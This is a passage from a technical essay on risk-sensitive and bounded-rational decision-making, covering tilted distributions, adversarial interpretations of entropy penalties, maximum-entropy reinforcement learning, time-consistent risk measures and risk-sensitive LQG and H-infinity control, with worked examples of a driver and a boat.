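For finite β, the tilted distribution can differ greatly from the distribution of the worst of n draws. The worst of n draws for the coast road is a flood with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.2 for a single draw. At β = −1 the tilted probability of a flood is 0.9998, and the opponent would need the worst of about 39 draws to match it. Rejection sampling produces this probability in five draws on average, because the opponent recognises the worst outcome and stops. If the driver measured payoffs in units ten times as large, so that the road paid 1 or 0, β = −1 would correspond to between two and three draws. No fixed rule can convert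 β into a number of draws, because the tilted distribution depends on the size of the payoffs, while the best or worst of several draws depends only on how they rank.

The match is exact in one case. In the thermodynamics paper, Ortega and Braun compare the two distributions for draws from a continuous range of values. If the payoff of each value is the logarithm of the probability that a single draw does not exceed it, tilting with β = m − 1 gives the distribution of the largest of m draws. But then the source of the draws determines the payoffs, whereas the driver's payoffs do not depend on how often floods occur.

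The printed proof of the theorem also has a gap. It finds a rate at which each option's probability shrinks under each distribution, then uses the largest of these rates to bound every difference. It needs the smallest, because the slowest rate limits how fast the bound can shrink. In the opponent's version of the coast road, the rates for a dry road are 10 for the tilted distribution and 0.22 for sampling. The difference shrinks roughly like 0.8ⁿ, far more slowly than a bound with rate 10 requires.

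The best option needs separate treatment because both of its rates are zero and the bound gives no information. The probabilities sum to one, so the error at the best option must cancel the sum of the errors at the other options, and it shrinks as they do. With these changes, the proof works when no two payoffs are equal. The constants in the bound then depend on the payoffs and the default probabilities, although in the theorem as stated they depend only on the sampling distribution.

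### A helper that produces the same odds

The word "adversarial" faces a more basic objection, which follows from a result in Ortega and colleagues. They call two decision problems equivalent if both turn the same default probabilities into the same final probabilities and have the same certainty equivalent V. Any non-zero β can be replaced by another value β′ if the payoffs change to

U′(y) = V + (β/β′)[U(y) − V].

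This multiplies each payoff's distance from V by β/β′. For the coast road at β = −0.2, where V is 5.88, changing β to −0.4 halves the distances and gives payoffs of 7.94 and 2.94. Changing it to +0.2 reverses the distances, so the payoff is 1.77 for a dry road and 11.77 for a flood. The opponent is now a helper that favors the flood because it gives the driver the higher payoff, but the chance of a flood is still 0.65 and the value is still 5.88. The same odds and value can come from a hostile or a helpful environment, so "adversarial" has a meaning only once the payoffs are fixed.

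This is a minor problem for an engineer designing a controller, because the engineer chooses the payoffs. It is more serious for an observer who tries to infer both the payoffs and β from behaviour. The observer needs independent evidence about the payoffs, and could get it by asking the driver to choose between a road that is certainly dry and one that is certainly flooded.

The equivalence also holds for only one reference model at a time. If the chance of a flood under p0 falls to 0.1, the driver who faces an adversary, with payoffs of 10 and 0, raises the value of the road to 7.53, while the driver who has a helper, with payoffs of 1.77 and 11.77, lowers it to 4.24. An observer can therefore distinguish the two accounts by comparing several decisions in which p0 changes but the payoffs and β stay the same, although one decision isn't enough.

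### An adversary that changes the payoffs

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, found an adversary in a different part of the theory, the agent's own choice of action. Their agent has a positive α and a default policy p0(x), which gives a probability for each action. It maximises its average payoff minus 1/α times the relative entropy of its policy from the default. Ortega and Lee show that it would choose the same policy if it were solving

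max over p, min over C, of Σ p(x)[U(x) − C(x)] + Σ p0(x) exp(αC(x)).

The agent chooses a policy p, and an imaginary adversary then subtracts a cost C(x) from the payoff of each action. The second sum is the adversary's penalty, which grows exponentially with the cost. Setting the derivative with respect to C(x) to zero gives the adversary's best choice,

C*(x) = (1/α) ln[p(x)/(αp0(x))].

Substituting this into the expression turns the adversary's part into −1/α times the relative entropy, plus a constant that doesn't affect the agent's choice. The adversary subtracts the most from the actions whose probability the agent has raised furthest above the default.

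Suppose α = 1 and the agent chooses between two actions with payoffs of 2 and 1 and equal default probabilities. It chooses the better action 73 per cent of the time. The adversary subtracts 0.38 from the better action's payoff and adds 0.62 to the worse one's, which leaves both at 1.62. It adds to the worse payoff because doing so reduces its penalty and the agent seldom takes that action. If the agent always took the better action, the adversary would subtract ln 2 from that action's payoff, leaving 1.31.

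Randomising protects the agent here because this adversary responds to the policy and not to the action the agent takes, much as in matching pennies when both players show their coins at once. Ortega and Lee prove that the adversary's costs always leave every action with the same net payoff. They compare this with a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's mixed strategy leaves the other indifferent among its choices. The equation for these equal payoffs is the condition that determines the tilted distribution. Ortega and Lee acknowledge that it was already known and give it a new interpretation.

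The same method derives an adversary from many other penalties. In portfolio theory, an investor subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average return, and the corresponding adversary is subject to a quadratic penalty. If the agent's objective has no penalty, the adversary can't change anything. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) extends the idea to a range of learning methods, including imitation learning. The adversary is another way of writing the penalty, and since such different objectives all have one, its presence doesn't show that the agent is in a conflict.

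### Changed payoffs and changed odds

The payoff-changing adversary has become important in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from experience which actions bring reward. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which is the same, up to a constant, as penalising relative entropy from a uniform default policy. In the two-move model, α is positive for this method and β is zero, because it takes an ordinary average over the environment's responses.

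In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) proved that a policy's score under maximum-entropy RL equals its worst-case reward when an adversary picks the reward function from a certain set. They tested this on ten slot-machine problems, each with five arms and noisy rewards. The maximum-entropy method converged to the policy with the best worst-case reward. Fictitious play, a standard method for solving games by repeated best replies, failed unless they let it observe the rewards of the arms it hadn't pulled.

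The adversary in this theorem adds −log q(x) to the reward of each action, where q can be any set of action probabilities. For rewards of 2 and 1, its best choice brings both to 2.31. Since −log q(x) is never negative, the adversary can't lower any reward, and it can't leave every reward unchanged. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, trace this kind of oddity to the use of entropy. If the penalty is instead relative entropy from a default policy whose probabilities add up to one, the adversary can leave every reward unchanged, and its best choice in the example brings both rewards to 1.62, which is ln 2 lower than before.

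The same random policy can make sense without an adversary. Eysenbach and Levine give the example of a cookie in one of two jars. Suppose the cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8, and the agent must use the same action probabilities at every attempt. If it always opens the left jar, it may never find the cookie. The policy that finds the cookie in the fewest attempts on average opens each jar with probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the cookie is there. It opens the left jar two-thirds of the time and needs 1.8 attempts on average. Maximum-entropy learning produces this policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of that chance.

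Brekelmans and colleagues state what the protection guarantees. Under any reward function in the set, the policy earns on average at least its penalised score under the original rewards. In a one-step problem with a relative-entropy penalty, the adversary may reduce the payoffs by amounts Δ(x) that satisfy

Σ p0(x) exp(αΔ(x)) ≤ 1.

Because the exponential function is convex, the average of Δ(x) under the default policy can't be positive, so the adversary can lower one payoff only if it raises another. The set therefore excludes lowering one road's payoff while leaving the other's unchanged.

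A more likely flood has that effect. A driver with α = 1 and β = 0 values the coast road at 8 and takes it 88 per cent of the time, and this policy has a penalised score of 7.43. If the chance of a flood rises from 0.2 to 0.4, both roads have an average payoff of 6, so the driver averages 6, and the randomness in its choice gives no guarantee against this change. Conversely, a driver with infinite α and β = −0.1 always takes the coast road and values it at 7.05. The opponent in the 2011 paper can make floods more likely but can't charge this driver a toll of 2 units, which would cut its average payoff to 6 even if the chance of a flood stayed at 0.2.

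Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, draw a similar distinction in problems with many steps. They prove an equality for changed rewards but only a lower bound for changed dynamics, meaning the probabilities of the environment's responses. For the lower bound, they also have to train the agent on a different reward. It combines the logarithm of the original reward, which must be positive, with a bonus for visiting states where the next state is hard to predict. The logarithm, often used in earlier work on risk-averse learning, makes low rewards count for more, and the bonus should leave an adversary less to exploit.

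Eysenbach and Levine also tested a change in the dynamics directly. They trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put a barrier in the way. The policy from standard reinforcement learning used the same route every time and almost always hit the barrier, while the maximum-entropy policy used many routes and often went around it. In both their analysis and their experiments, they found this robustness only when the entropy bonus was relatively large.

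## Decisions over many steps

In the driver's problem so far, one choice leads to one uncertain outcome. Control problems usually involve a long sequence of choices and outcomes, so the planner has to combine the certainty equivalents of the steps into a value for the whole sequence. In their paper on sequential decisions, Ortega and Braun do this with a single recursion, in which β can differ between nodes of the decision tree.

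### The generalised optimality equation

Let h be the history of everything that has happened so far, and x the next move, whether it belongs to the agent or to the environment. The move has default probability p0(x|h) and brings an immediate payoff R(x|h). Each fork, or node, has its own inverse temperature β(h), and its value is

V(h) = (1/β(h)) ln Σ p0(x|h) exp(β(h)[R(x|h) + V(hx)]).

Here hx is the history after the move x, and V is zero at the end of the tree. Ortega and Braun call this the generalised optimality equation. It is the one-step certainty equivalent with R(x|h) + V(hx) in place of the payoff, so its three limits are again the maximum, the average and the minimum.

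If β is infinite at the agent's nodes and zero at the environment's, an action a followed by a response y gives

V(h) = max over a of { R(a|h) + Σ p0(y|ha) [R(y|ha) + V(hay)] }.

This is the Bellman equation, the standard recursion of optimal control and another form of expectimax. Setting β to minus infinity at the environment's nodes gives minimax. Setting it to minus infinity at an opponent's moves and to zero at dice rolls gives expectiminimax.

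Intermediate values of β are useful too. Suppose the coast road floods only when a storm overwhelms a drain beside it. Storms come with probability 0.4 and the drain fails in half of them, so the chance of a flood is still 0.2. The environment now has two nodes, and the value of the coast road depends on β at each.

| β at the storm node | β at the drain node | Recursion | Value of the coast road |
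|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Bellman | 8.00 |
| 0 | −∞ | Expectiminimax | 6.00 |
| −∞ | −∞ | Minimax | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | Risk-sensitive, one β | 5.88 |
| 0 | −0.2 | Caution about the drain only | 7.13 |
| −0.2 | 0 | Caution about storms only | 7.38 |

A driver with long weather records who has never inspected the drain might choose the fifth row. The distribution of payoffs under the reference model is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from where the driver applies caution.

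Ortega and Braun derive the variation in β rather than assuming it. They start by applying the free energy functional to a whole trajectory, which gives every node the same temperature. They then use the equivalence between decision problems described earlier to change the temperature and the payoffs node by node. Ortega and colleagues point out a strange result of this freedom, which is that a bounded version of a minimax problem has an equivalent in which the agent picks a harmful action in the hope that the environment will save it. For a designer who starts with fixed payoffs, the derivation shows that a tree with mixed temperatures is a legitimate free energy problem, but not how to choose the temperatures.

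### Stage by stage or all at once

Risk-sensitive control, as Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced it in 1972, applies the exponential once, to the total payoff over all steps, rather than at each node. The recursion gives the same answer if β is the same at every environment node, the agent is perfectly rational and there is no discounting.

To prove this, fix a policy, which is a rule that picks an action after each history. Let S(h) be the total payoff still to come after h. The claim is that the recursion gives

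V(h) = (1/β) ln E[exp(βS(h)) | h],

where E is the average under the reference model. At the last environment node this is just the definition of the certainty equivalent. Suppose it holds one step later, after the response y. Then exp(βV(hy)) is the average of exp(βS(hy)) given hy, and so

Σ p0(y|h) exp(βR(y|h)) exp(βV(hy)) = E[exp(β(R + S(hy))) | h] = E[exp(βS(h)) | h].

Taking the logarithm and dividing by β proves the claim at h. At the agent's own nodes, the fixed policy only adds the payoff of its action, and the formula leaves this added term unchanged. Repeating the argument back to the start shows that the two methods agree for every policy.

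They also lead to the same best policy. The value of a node rises whenever the value of any node that can follow it rises, so choosing the best action at each step, working backward from the last, produces the policy with the highest overall value.

For two independent trips on the coast road at β = −0.2, the recursion gives 5.88 + 5.88 = 11.77 after rounding. The total payoff is 20 with probability 0.64, 10 with probability 0.32 and 0 with probability 0.04, and applying the formula to it once gives

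−5 ln(0.64e⁻⁴ + 0.32e⁻² + 0.04) = 11.77.

The proof works because the exponential at one node cancels the logarithm from the next. If β differs between two environment nodes, as in the last two rows of the table, the exponential and logarithm no longer cancel. An agent with finite α also prevents the cancellation, unless α equals β.

### Discounting produces two different opponents

Planners often discount later payoffs, multiplying a payoff t steps ahead by δᵗ, where δ is a number below one. With δ = 0.5 and β = −0.2, consider the coast road tomorrow. One method applies the formula to the discounted payoff, which is 5 or 0:

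−5 ln(0.8e⁻¹ + 0.2) = 3.52.

The other finds tomorrow's certainty equivalent, 5.88, and discounts it to 2.94. Without discounting the two methods would agree.

The two values differ because only the second method discounts the opponent's penalty for changing the odds. In the first method, discounting halves the harm that a flood does but leaves the penalty at 5 units per nat. That is 10 units per nat measured in tomorrow's payoffs, so tomorrow's opponent acts as if β were −0.1. It raises the chance of a flood to 0.40, which makes the road worth 7.05 tomorrow, or 3.52 after discounting. On day t the effective parameter is βδᵗ, so the opponent weakens over time until it barely changes the odds. In the second method the penalty shrinks along with the payoff, so the opponent raises the chance of a flood to 0.65 every day.

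Because the opponent weakens over time, the best policy also changes over time. The driver switches roads at β = −0.190, so with β = −0.2 the driver takes the inland road today and plans to take the coast road tomorrow. If the driver restarts the calculation tomorrow, β is −0.2 again and the driver takes the inland road, contrary to the plan. If the driver keeps counting from the original date, the driver follows the plan, but the policy then depends on the date even though the roads, the weather and the payoffs stay the same.

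Control theorists encountered this problem in linear systems. Hopkins (1994), in *Exponential linear quadratic optimal control with discounting*, found that the optimal control varies over time in a problem with an infinite horizon and constant coefficients, where one would expect a constant rule. Hansen and Sargent (2014), in *Discounted Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Control*, describe the same behaviour in earlier work that discounted the payoff first. In that work, the effects of the risk parameter "wear off", and the decision rules converge to those of a controller that ignores risk.

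When the opponent's strength stays the same over time, the controller can use a stationary policy, which depends only on the current state. *Average optimality for risk-sensitive control with general state space* sets up a game in which the discount factor multiplies both the cost and the relative entropy. For bounded costs, the resulting equation has a unique solution, and a stationary policy attains it.

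This constancy has its own drawback. Suppose the driver has already committed to tomorrow's coast road, and a forecaster can reveal today whether it will flood. The uncertainty then belongs to today's step, where the opponent faces the full penalty of 5 units per nat but discounting halves the harm. The road's value under the recursion rises from 2.94 to 3.52, so the driver would give up as much as 0.58 units of today's payoff for news that can't affect the trip. Applying the formula to the discounted payoff gives 3.52 regardless of when the news arrives.

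### Time consistency

A valuation is time consistent if you can replace everything that follows each intermediate node with its certainty equivalent without changing today's value. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) show in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* that this is equivalent to requiring that if one plan will certainly be worth at least as much as another tomorrow, it is worth at least as much today.

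Borkar (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Control, Single Controller Games and Linear Programming*, notes that a weighted sum of mean and variance fails this test. Suppose the driver's car fails to start on half of all mornings, for a payoff of 0, and the driver scores plans by the mean payoff minus 0.1 times the variance. On a morning when the car has started, the coast road scores 8 − 1.6 = 6.4 and beats the inland road's 6. The evening before, the coast road has a mean of 4 and a variance of 24, so it scores 1.6, while the inland road has a mean of 3 and a variance of 9, so it scores 2.1. The driver therefore plans to take the inland road but, if the car starts, takes the coast road. With the exact formula and a fixed β, a plan's value in the evening rises with its value in the morning, so the ranking can't reverse.

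Few other rules are time-consistent if the value may depend only on the distribution of the final payoff. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, add three mild requirements. A payoff that is never lower must not have a lower value, a sure extra amount must raise the value by exactly that amount, and the rule must take into account any possible loss, however unlikely. They prove that the only time-consistent rules left are the entropic ones, (1/β) ln E[exp(βX)], with the plain average at β = 0 and the worst case at β = −∞. The best case is excluded because it ignores possible losses.

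Their proof builds every payoff out of small bets. Each bet wins or loses ε with equal probability, plus a sure amount that brings its value to zero. For exactly one β, the entropic formula also values this adjusted bet at zero. Repeating the bet produces a random walk, and by time consistency the value of its final position equals its starting point under any bounded stopping rule. A suitable stopping rule can make the final position follow almost any bounded distribution. Since a payoff's value depends only on its distribution, every payoff with that distribution has a value equal to the walk's starting point, which is also its entropic value. As ε shrinks, the approximation becomes exact, and the same β works for all payoffs.

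Without the requirement about sure amounts, and with slightly stronger continuity conditions, Kupper and Schachermayer obtain every certainty equivalent of the form u⁻¹(E[u(X)]), where u is any continuous increasing utility function. For example, if u(x) = ln(1 + x), a driver who has earned nothing so far values the coast road at 5.81 and takes the inland road. After earning 10, the same driver values another trip by the coast road at 7.45 and takes it. This behaviour is time consistent, but the controller has to keep track of its past payoffs, which an entropic controller doesn't need to do.

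Average value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes that make up a given share of the probability, is popular in finance but fails the test, because it can rank one plan higher today even though the other will rank higher tomorrow whatever happens. Suppose the share is one half and a fair coin is tossed tomorrow. Plan X pays 0 or 20 with equal chance after heads, and 10 or 20 with equal chance after tails. Plan Y pays exactly 1 after heads and 11 after tails. Once the coin has landed, the worst half of X's outcomes averages 0 after heads and 10 after tails, so Y ranks higher either way. Before the toss, the worst half of X's outcomes averages 5 and the worst half of Y's averages 1, so X ranks higher.

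Applying average value at risk one step at a time removes the contradiction, giving 0 for X and 1 for Y. More generally, Cheridito and Kupper (2010) show in *Composition of Time-Consistent Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures in Discrete Time* that every time-consistent measure of this kind is a chain of one-step measures. Such a chain usually gives different values to payoffs that have the same distribution but become known at different times. Beiglböck and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the flow of information is part of the risk. If the value may depend on that flow as well as on the distribution, any suitable sequence of one-step measures qualifies. They also prove that if the value may depend only on the distribution, two periods are enough to force the entropic formula.

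The entropic formula is therefore special because it meets the requirement that timing should not matter. Ortega and Braun's equation with a different β at each node doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does the recursion that discounts stage values. Both are still time consistent, as long as the β assigned to each node does not change when the agent arrives there.

### One entropy budget or a fresh one every day

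So far the opponent has incurred a fixed penalty per nat of relative entropy. The constraint form instead limits the relative entropy, and it matters whether the limit applies to all steps together or to each step separately.

The driver now makes two trips, and coast road floods are independent under the reference model. The opponent has 0.105 nats to spend across both days, enough to raise the chance of a flood from 0.2 to 0.4 on one of them. If the driver takes the coast road twice, the opponent does the most harm by raising the chance to about 0.34 on both days, which leaves an average total of 13.2. No other plan guarantees a higher average when judged before the first trip. For instance, switching to the inland road after a flood guarantees only 12.8.

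Suppose the road floods on the first day. The driver updates every admissible model by Bayes' rule and looks for the worst. One admissible model keeps the first day's flood probability unchanged but raises the probability of a second flood after a first to 0.67. This change has a divergence of 0.52 nats, but a first-day flood has probability only 0.2 under this model, so the change uses 0.104 nats of the budget. Under this model the coast road is worth 3.3, and the driver abandons the plan and takes the inland road.

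An opponent allowed a fresh 0.052 nats each day also raises the chance of a flood to about 0.34 on each day, and the plan is again worth 13.2 at the start. After a flood on the first day, however, the highest flood chance the opponent can set for the second day is still 0.34, so the coast road is worth 6.6 and the driver keeps to the plan.

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, identified the property that separates the two cases. Their agent has a set of probability models and values each plan by its lowest expected utility over the set. They call the set rectangular if it contains every model made by combining the next-step probabilities of one member with the later probabilities of others. A fresh budget each day gives a rectangular set, but a single budget doesn't, because a combined model can use the whole budget in the next step and again later. Epstein and Schneider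 prove that such an agent's preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if the set is rectangular and the agent updates each model by Bayes' rule.

They concede that dynamic consistency may be limiting, as an Ellsberg urn shows. The urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion, so the chance of drawing red is known to be 1/3. Suppose the agent learns first whether the drawn ball is green and later its exact colour. In one model, all 60 are green, so the chance that the ball isn't green is 1/3, and a ball that isn't green must be red. In a second model, none is green, so the ball is certain not to be green, and its chance of being red is still 1/3 after the first step. To stay dynamically consistent, the agent must also consider combinations of one model's first step with the other's second step. Combining the second model's first step with the first model's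 second step makes red certain, and the opposite combination gives red a chance of 1/9. The agent therefore has to treat a chance known to be 1/3 as if it could be anywhere from 1/9 to 1.

A fixed penalty per nat of relative entropy keeps the plan consistent over time without pasting one-step distributions together. The relative entropy of a whole trajectory is the sum of its one-step relative entropies, each weighted by the probability, under the opponent's distribution, of reaching that step. The relative entropy the opponent used at earlier steps therefore doesn't restrict its choices at later ones.

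Recursion limits an agent's attitude to unknown probabilities more generally. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that in problems of consumption over time, recursion and the standard dynamic form of monotonicity together imply constant absolute ambiguity aversion. A sure gain in utility does not change how wary such an agent is of ambiguity, much as a sure payoff does not change how cautious the entropic controller is.

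### Controllers that run for ever

Without discounting, the total over an endless course usually grows without limit, so control theorists use an average per step. The literature works with costs c and a positive risk parameter θ, which equals −β. The risk-sensitive average cost is the limit, as n grows, of

(1/(θn)) ln E[exp(θ × total cost of the first n steps)].

A zero-sum game gives the same number. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the opponent then chooses a probability distribution over the next state. The opponent tries to maximize the average of the cost minus 1/θ times the relative entropy of its distribution from the reference model. The next state is drawn from the opponent's distribution, so only the opponent controls the transitions. The agent's action sets the cost of the step and the reference distribution, which determines the penalty for each distribution the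 opponent could choose.

Ordinary average cost can be found by discounting and letting δ approach one, but *Average optimality for risk-sensitive control with general state space* warns that this fails for the risk-sensitive average if one discounts in the usual way. For a driver who takes the coast road every day at β = −0.2, the average value per day is 5.88. Applying the formula to the discounted total and multiplying by 1 − δ gives a figure that tends to 7.01 instead, because the opponent weakens over time and the figure averages the road's value over every β between −0.2 and 0. Discounting the entropy charge as well gives 5.88 for every δ, and the paper uses that version of the game to take the limit.

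The paper covers very general state spaces and non-negative, possibly unbounded costs. It assumes that the available actions form a compact set, at least one policy has a finite average cost, and the costs and transition probabilities satisfy one of two sets of continuity conditions. A further boundedness condition makes the system reach "good states" quickly enough. Under these assumptions, a stationary policy is optimal.

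The last condition is there because the average can depend on where the system starts if θ is large. Consider a machine with a fault that costs 1 a day and persists from one day to the next with probability 1/2. Once the fault clears, it never returns and the machine costs nothing. The ordinary average cost is therefore zero from either state. But the opponent can keep the fault going by using ln 2, or about 0.69, nats a day. At θ = 1 the penalty for this is 0.69 a day, which is less than the harm of 1, so the average cost is 0.31 for a machine that starts with the fault and 0 for one that starts without it. Below θ = 0.69 the penalty exceeds the harm, so the opponent lets the fault clear and both averages are zero.

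Arapostathis and Borkar (2021), in *Linear and Dynamic Programs for Risk-Sensitive Cost Minimization*, allow the average to depend on the starting state, but assume finitely many states and actions. They set θ = 1 and treat the problem as a single-controller game, a type for which game theorists already had a linear program. Let g(i) be the average cost starting from state i, V(i) a relative value for that state, y(u|i) the probability of action u, and D the relative entropy. The program minimises the sum of g(i) subject to

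g(i) ≥ Σ q(j|i) g(j),

V(i) + g(i) ≥ Σ y(u|i) [c(i,u) − D(q(·|i) ‖ p0(·|i,u))] + Σ q(j|i) V(j),

for every state i and every choice q of the opponent. The sums run over the next states j and the actions u. There are finitely many variables but infinitely many constraints, since q varies continuously, and Arapostathis and Borkar reach the program as the limit of finite ones. Borkar later added a ceiling on a second risk-sensitive cost, such as energy use alongside delay.

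Arapostathis and Borkar also claim that the order of moves makes no difference and that the agent has an optimal policy without randomisation. This can't hold in general, because in their game q depends on the state but not on the action. Suppose a driver chooses each day between two coast roads. Each road has a 0.2 probability of stranding the driver for the following day, at a cost of 2, after which the driver starts again from home. The risk-sensitive average cost is 0.52 a day, whichever road the driver takes, even if a coin toss decides. In the game, however, tossing a coin prevents the opponent from stranding the driver. If the opponent gives any probability to stranding the driver on one road, its charge is infinite whenever the driver takes the other, where that outcome is impossible. It therefore has to let the driver through every day, which carries a charge of ln(1/0.8), or 0.22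 nats. This makes the value of the game −0.22, but the average can't be negative when the costs never are.

The equality does hold if the opponent sees the action before choosing, as in the 2007 game, or if the agent cannot randomise and the opponent replies to its policy. The linear program allows randomisation through y and gives −0.22 for the two roads. Restricting y to zeros and ones would correct the answer, but the problem would no longer be a linear program.

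## Linear systems with Gaussian noise

The game for long-run average cost rarely has a simple solution, but it does when the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic. Jacobson (1973) showed in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* that in this setting an exponential cost leads to the same controller as a game against the disturbance. In 2011, Ortega and Braun derived risk-sensitive and robust control from one formula.

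Their claim about robust control also has a limit in the Gaussian case. They derive the robust controller by letting the opponent's penalty fall to zero so that the opponent can choose the worst outcome, but a Gaussian disturbance has no worst outcome.

### A boat in gusty wind

Let x be a boat's distance from its planned line, u the helmsman's correction and w a gust. The next distance is

x′ = x + u + w.

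Under the reference model, the gusts are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The cost at each step is x² + u², so drifting and steering hard both increase it. The helmsman minimises the risk-sensitive average cost, with θ = −β as before.

At θ = 0 this is ordinary linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, and the best rule is u = −0.618x. A stronger wind raises the average cost but doesn't change the rule, so the helmsman can steer as if there were no gusts. Control theorists call this the certainty equivalence principle, which is a different idea from the certainty equivalent.

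For other values of θ, suppose that the cost still to come from the next position is Px′² plus a constant, where P is a number to be found. Write m for x + u. The helmsman then needs the average of exp(θP(m + w)²) over the gust. Since the Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−w²/2), the exponent to integrate is θP(m + w)² − w²/2. Completing the square turns it into

θPm²/(1 − 2θP) − ½(1 − 2θP)(w − w\*)², with w\* = 2θPm/(1 − 2θP).

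If 2θP is less than 1, the second term describes a Gaussian curve with variance 1/(1 − 2θP), and integrating it gives the factor (1 − 2θP)^(−1/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by θ leaves

Pm²/(1 − 2θP) − (1/2θ) ln(1 − 2θP).

Now suppose an opponent chooses w in place of the random gust, with a penalty of w²/(2θ). The opponent maximises P(m + w)² − w²/(2θ), which is the exponent above divided by θ. Its best choice is therefore w\*, and the maximum is Pm²/(1 − 2θP). This equals the risk-sensitive objective without the logarithm, which depends on neither x nor u, so it does not affect the steering.

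The term w²/(2θ) is a relative entropy penalty. Moving the mean of a unit-variance Gaussian by w produces a relative entropy of w²/2 nats, and the penalty is 1/θ per nat. The logarithmic term appears because the opponent in the entropy game also makes the wind more variable. The tilted distribution of the gust has mean w\* and variance 1/(1 − 2θP).

To find P, write P̃ for P/(1 − 2θP). The helmsman minimises x² + u² + P̃(x + u)², so u = −P̃x/(1 + P̃) and the minimum is x²[1 + P̃/(1 + P̃)]. For a rule that stays the same at every step, the number in brackets must equal P. This condition is the Riccati equation of the problem, and it simplifies to

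P² − P − 1/(1 − 2θ) = 0.

The positive solution is

P = (1 + √(1 + 4/(1 − 2θ)))/2, and the rule is u = −(P − 1)x.

The factor P − 1 is the gain, the share of the boat's displacement that the helmsman tries to remove in one step.

| θ | Gain | Average cost per step under the reference model | Risk-sensitive cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.541 | 1.64 | 1.34 |
| 0 | 0.618 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
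| 0.1 | 0.725 | 1.65 | 2.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.884 | 1.81 | 3.50 |
| 0.25 (limit) | 1 | 2.00 | infinite |

A risk-averse helmsman steers harder, which at θ = 0.2 raises the average cost by about 12 per cent if the reference model is right.

### Breakdown

The driver on the coast road could have any β, because a flood lowers the payoff by only 10 units however pessimistic the driver is, but the helmsman's θ must stay below 0.25. At that value, P reaches 2 and 2θP reaches 1. The exponential of the cost then has an infinite average, because it grows as fast as the Gaussian density falls. Peter Whittle, who developed the theory after Jacobson, called this point breakdown.

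The value 0.25 comes from considering a helmsman with a gain of 1, who cancels the whole displacement at every step. Each position is then just the last gust, w, so every gust adds w² to the cost for the drift and w² for the correction. The average of exp(2θw²) is finite only if θ is below 0.25, and no other rule keeps the cost finite in the long run at a higher θ. Every rule has an infinite cost after two gusts at θ = 0.3, and after one gust at θ = 0.5, so the criterion can't rank the rules.

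The risk-sensitive cost of a given rule can become infinite at a lower θ. For the ordinary LQG rule, with a gain of 0.618, it is infinite from about θ = 0.138. At θ = 0.2, a helmsman using this rule would therefore have an infinite risk-sensitive cost, while one using a gain of 0.884 would have a finite one, although the LQG rule has the lower average cost under the reference model.

Breakdown at a finite θ depends on the quadratic cost. If the cost of the boat's drift were |x| instead of x², the average of the exponentiated cost would be finite for every θ, because the Gaussian density eventually falls faster than exp(θ|w|) grows. But the certainty equivalent of a single gust would still be roughly θ/2 for large θ, so it would grow without limit. Under either cost, an opponent who can choose unbounded gusts without penalty can make the cost arbitrarily large, whatever the policy.

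### From Jacobson's games to Whittle's estimates

Jacobson solved two problems with exponential criteria and matched each with a game. The risk-averse controller corresponds to a noncooperative game, in which the disturbance works against the controller, and the risk-seeking controller corresponds to a cooperative game. In the boat problem, a negative θ turns the wind from an opponent into a helper, so the helmsman leaves part of the correction to it. The gain is 0.541 at θ = −0.1 and tends to zero as θ goes to minus infinity.

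Both controllers are linear, as in LQG control, but Jacobson pointed out that they depend on the noise covariance, so certainty equivalence fails. If the gusts have variance σ², the product θσ² replaces θ in the formula for P. Doubling the variance at θ = 0.1 therefore raises the gain from 0.725 to 0.884.

Whittle (1981) extended Jacobson's work and derived modified versions of the certainty equivalence principle and the separation theorem. In ordinary LQG control, the separation theorem lets a controller with imperfect instruments estimate the state first and then act as if the estimate were exact. Whittle showed that the risk-sensitive controller is still linear and still uses a version of the Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating the state of a linear system. (His θ has the opposite sign from the one used here, so −θ measures risk aversion.) *The risk-sensitive certainty equivalence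 principle* (1986) states the modified principle as a theorem for linear systems with noisy observations.

In the game, an opponent who can choose the gusts can also choose whatever the helmsman can't see. Suppose fog hides the boat's position for one step, the best estimate is x̂ with variance 1, and the fog then lifts for good. The opponent may place the boat at any x, with a penalty of (x − x̂)²/(2θ). At θ = 0.1 it chooses 1.53x̂, which is about 50% farther from the planned line than the estimate. The helmsman applies the usual gain of 0.725 to that position and steers by −1.11x̂, which more than cancels the estimated deviation. A risk-neutral helmsman would apply a gain of 0.618 to the estimate itself.

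Estimation and control therefore remain separate calculations, but the helmsman no longer acts on the most likely position. Poor information also causes breakdown at a lower θ. At θ = 0.2 the helmsman can keep the cost finite in clear weather, but with one step of this fog the cost is infinite whatever correction he makes.

### H-infinity control

Jacobson derived his game, which has no random gusts, from a problem about probabilities. George Zames and others developed H-infinity control from about 1980. It starts without probabilities, and the designer asks how much the system can amplify a disturbance.

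Let the boat start on its planned line and let the gusts be any sequence with a finite sum of squares, which engineers call its energy. The amplification is

Σ(x² + u²) / Σw².

An H-infinity controller keeps this ratio below a chosen level γ² for every such sequence. Here γ is a bound on the H-infinity norm, the largest factor by which the system can multiply the size of a disturbance, measured as the square root of its energy. The limit on the cost is proportional to the energy of the wind, so wind with a hundred times the energy may cause a hundred times the cost.

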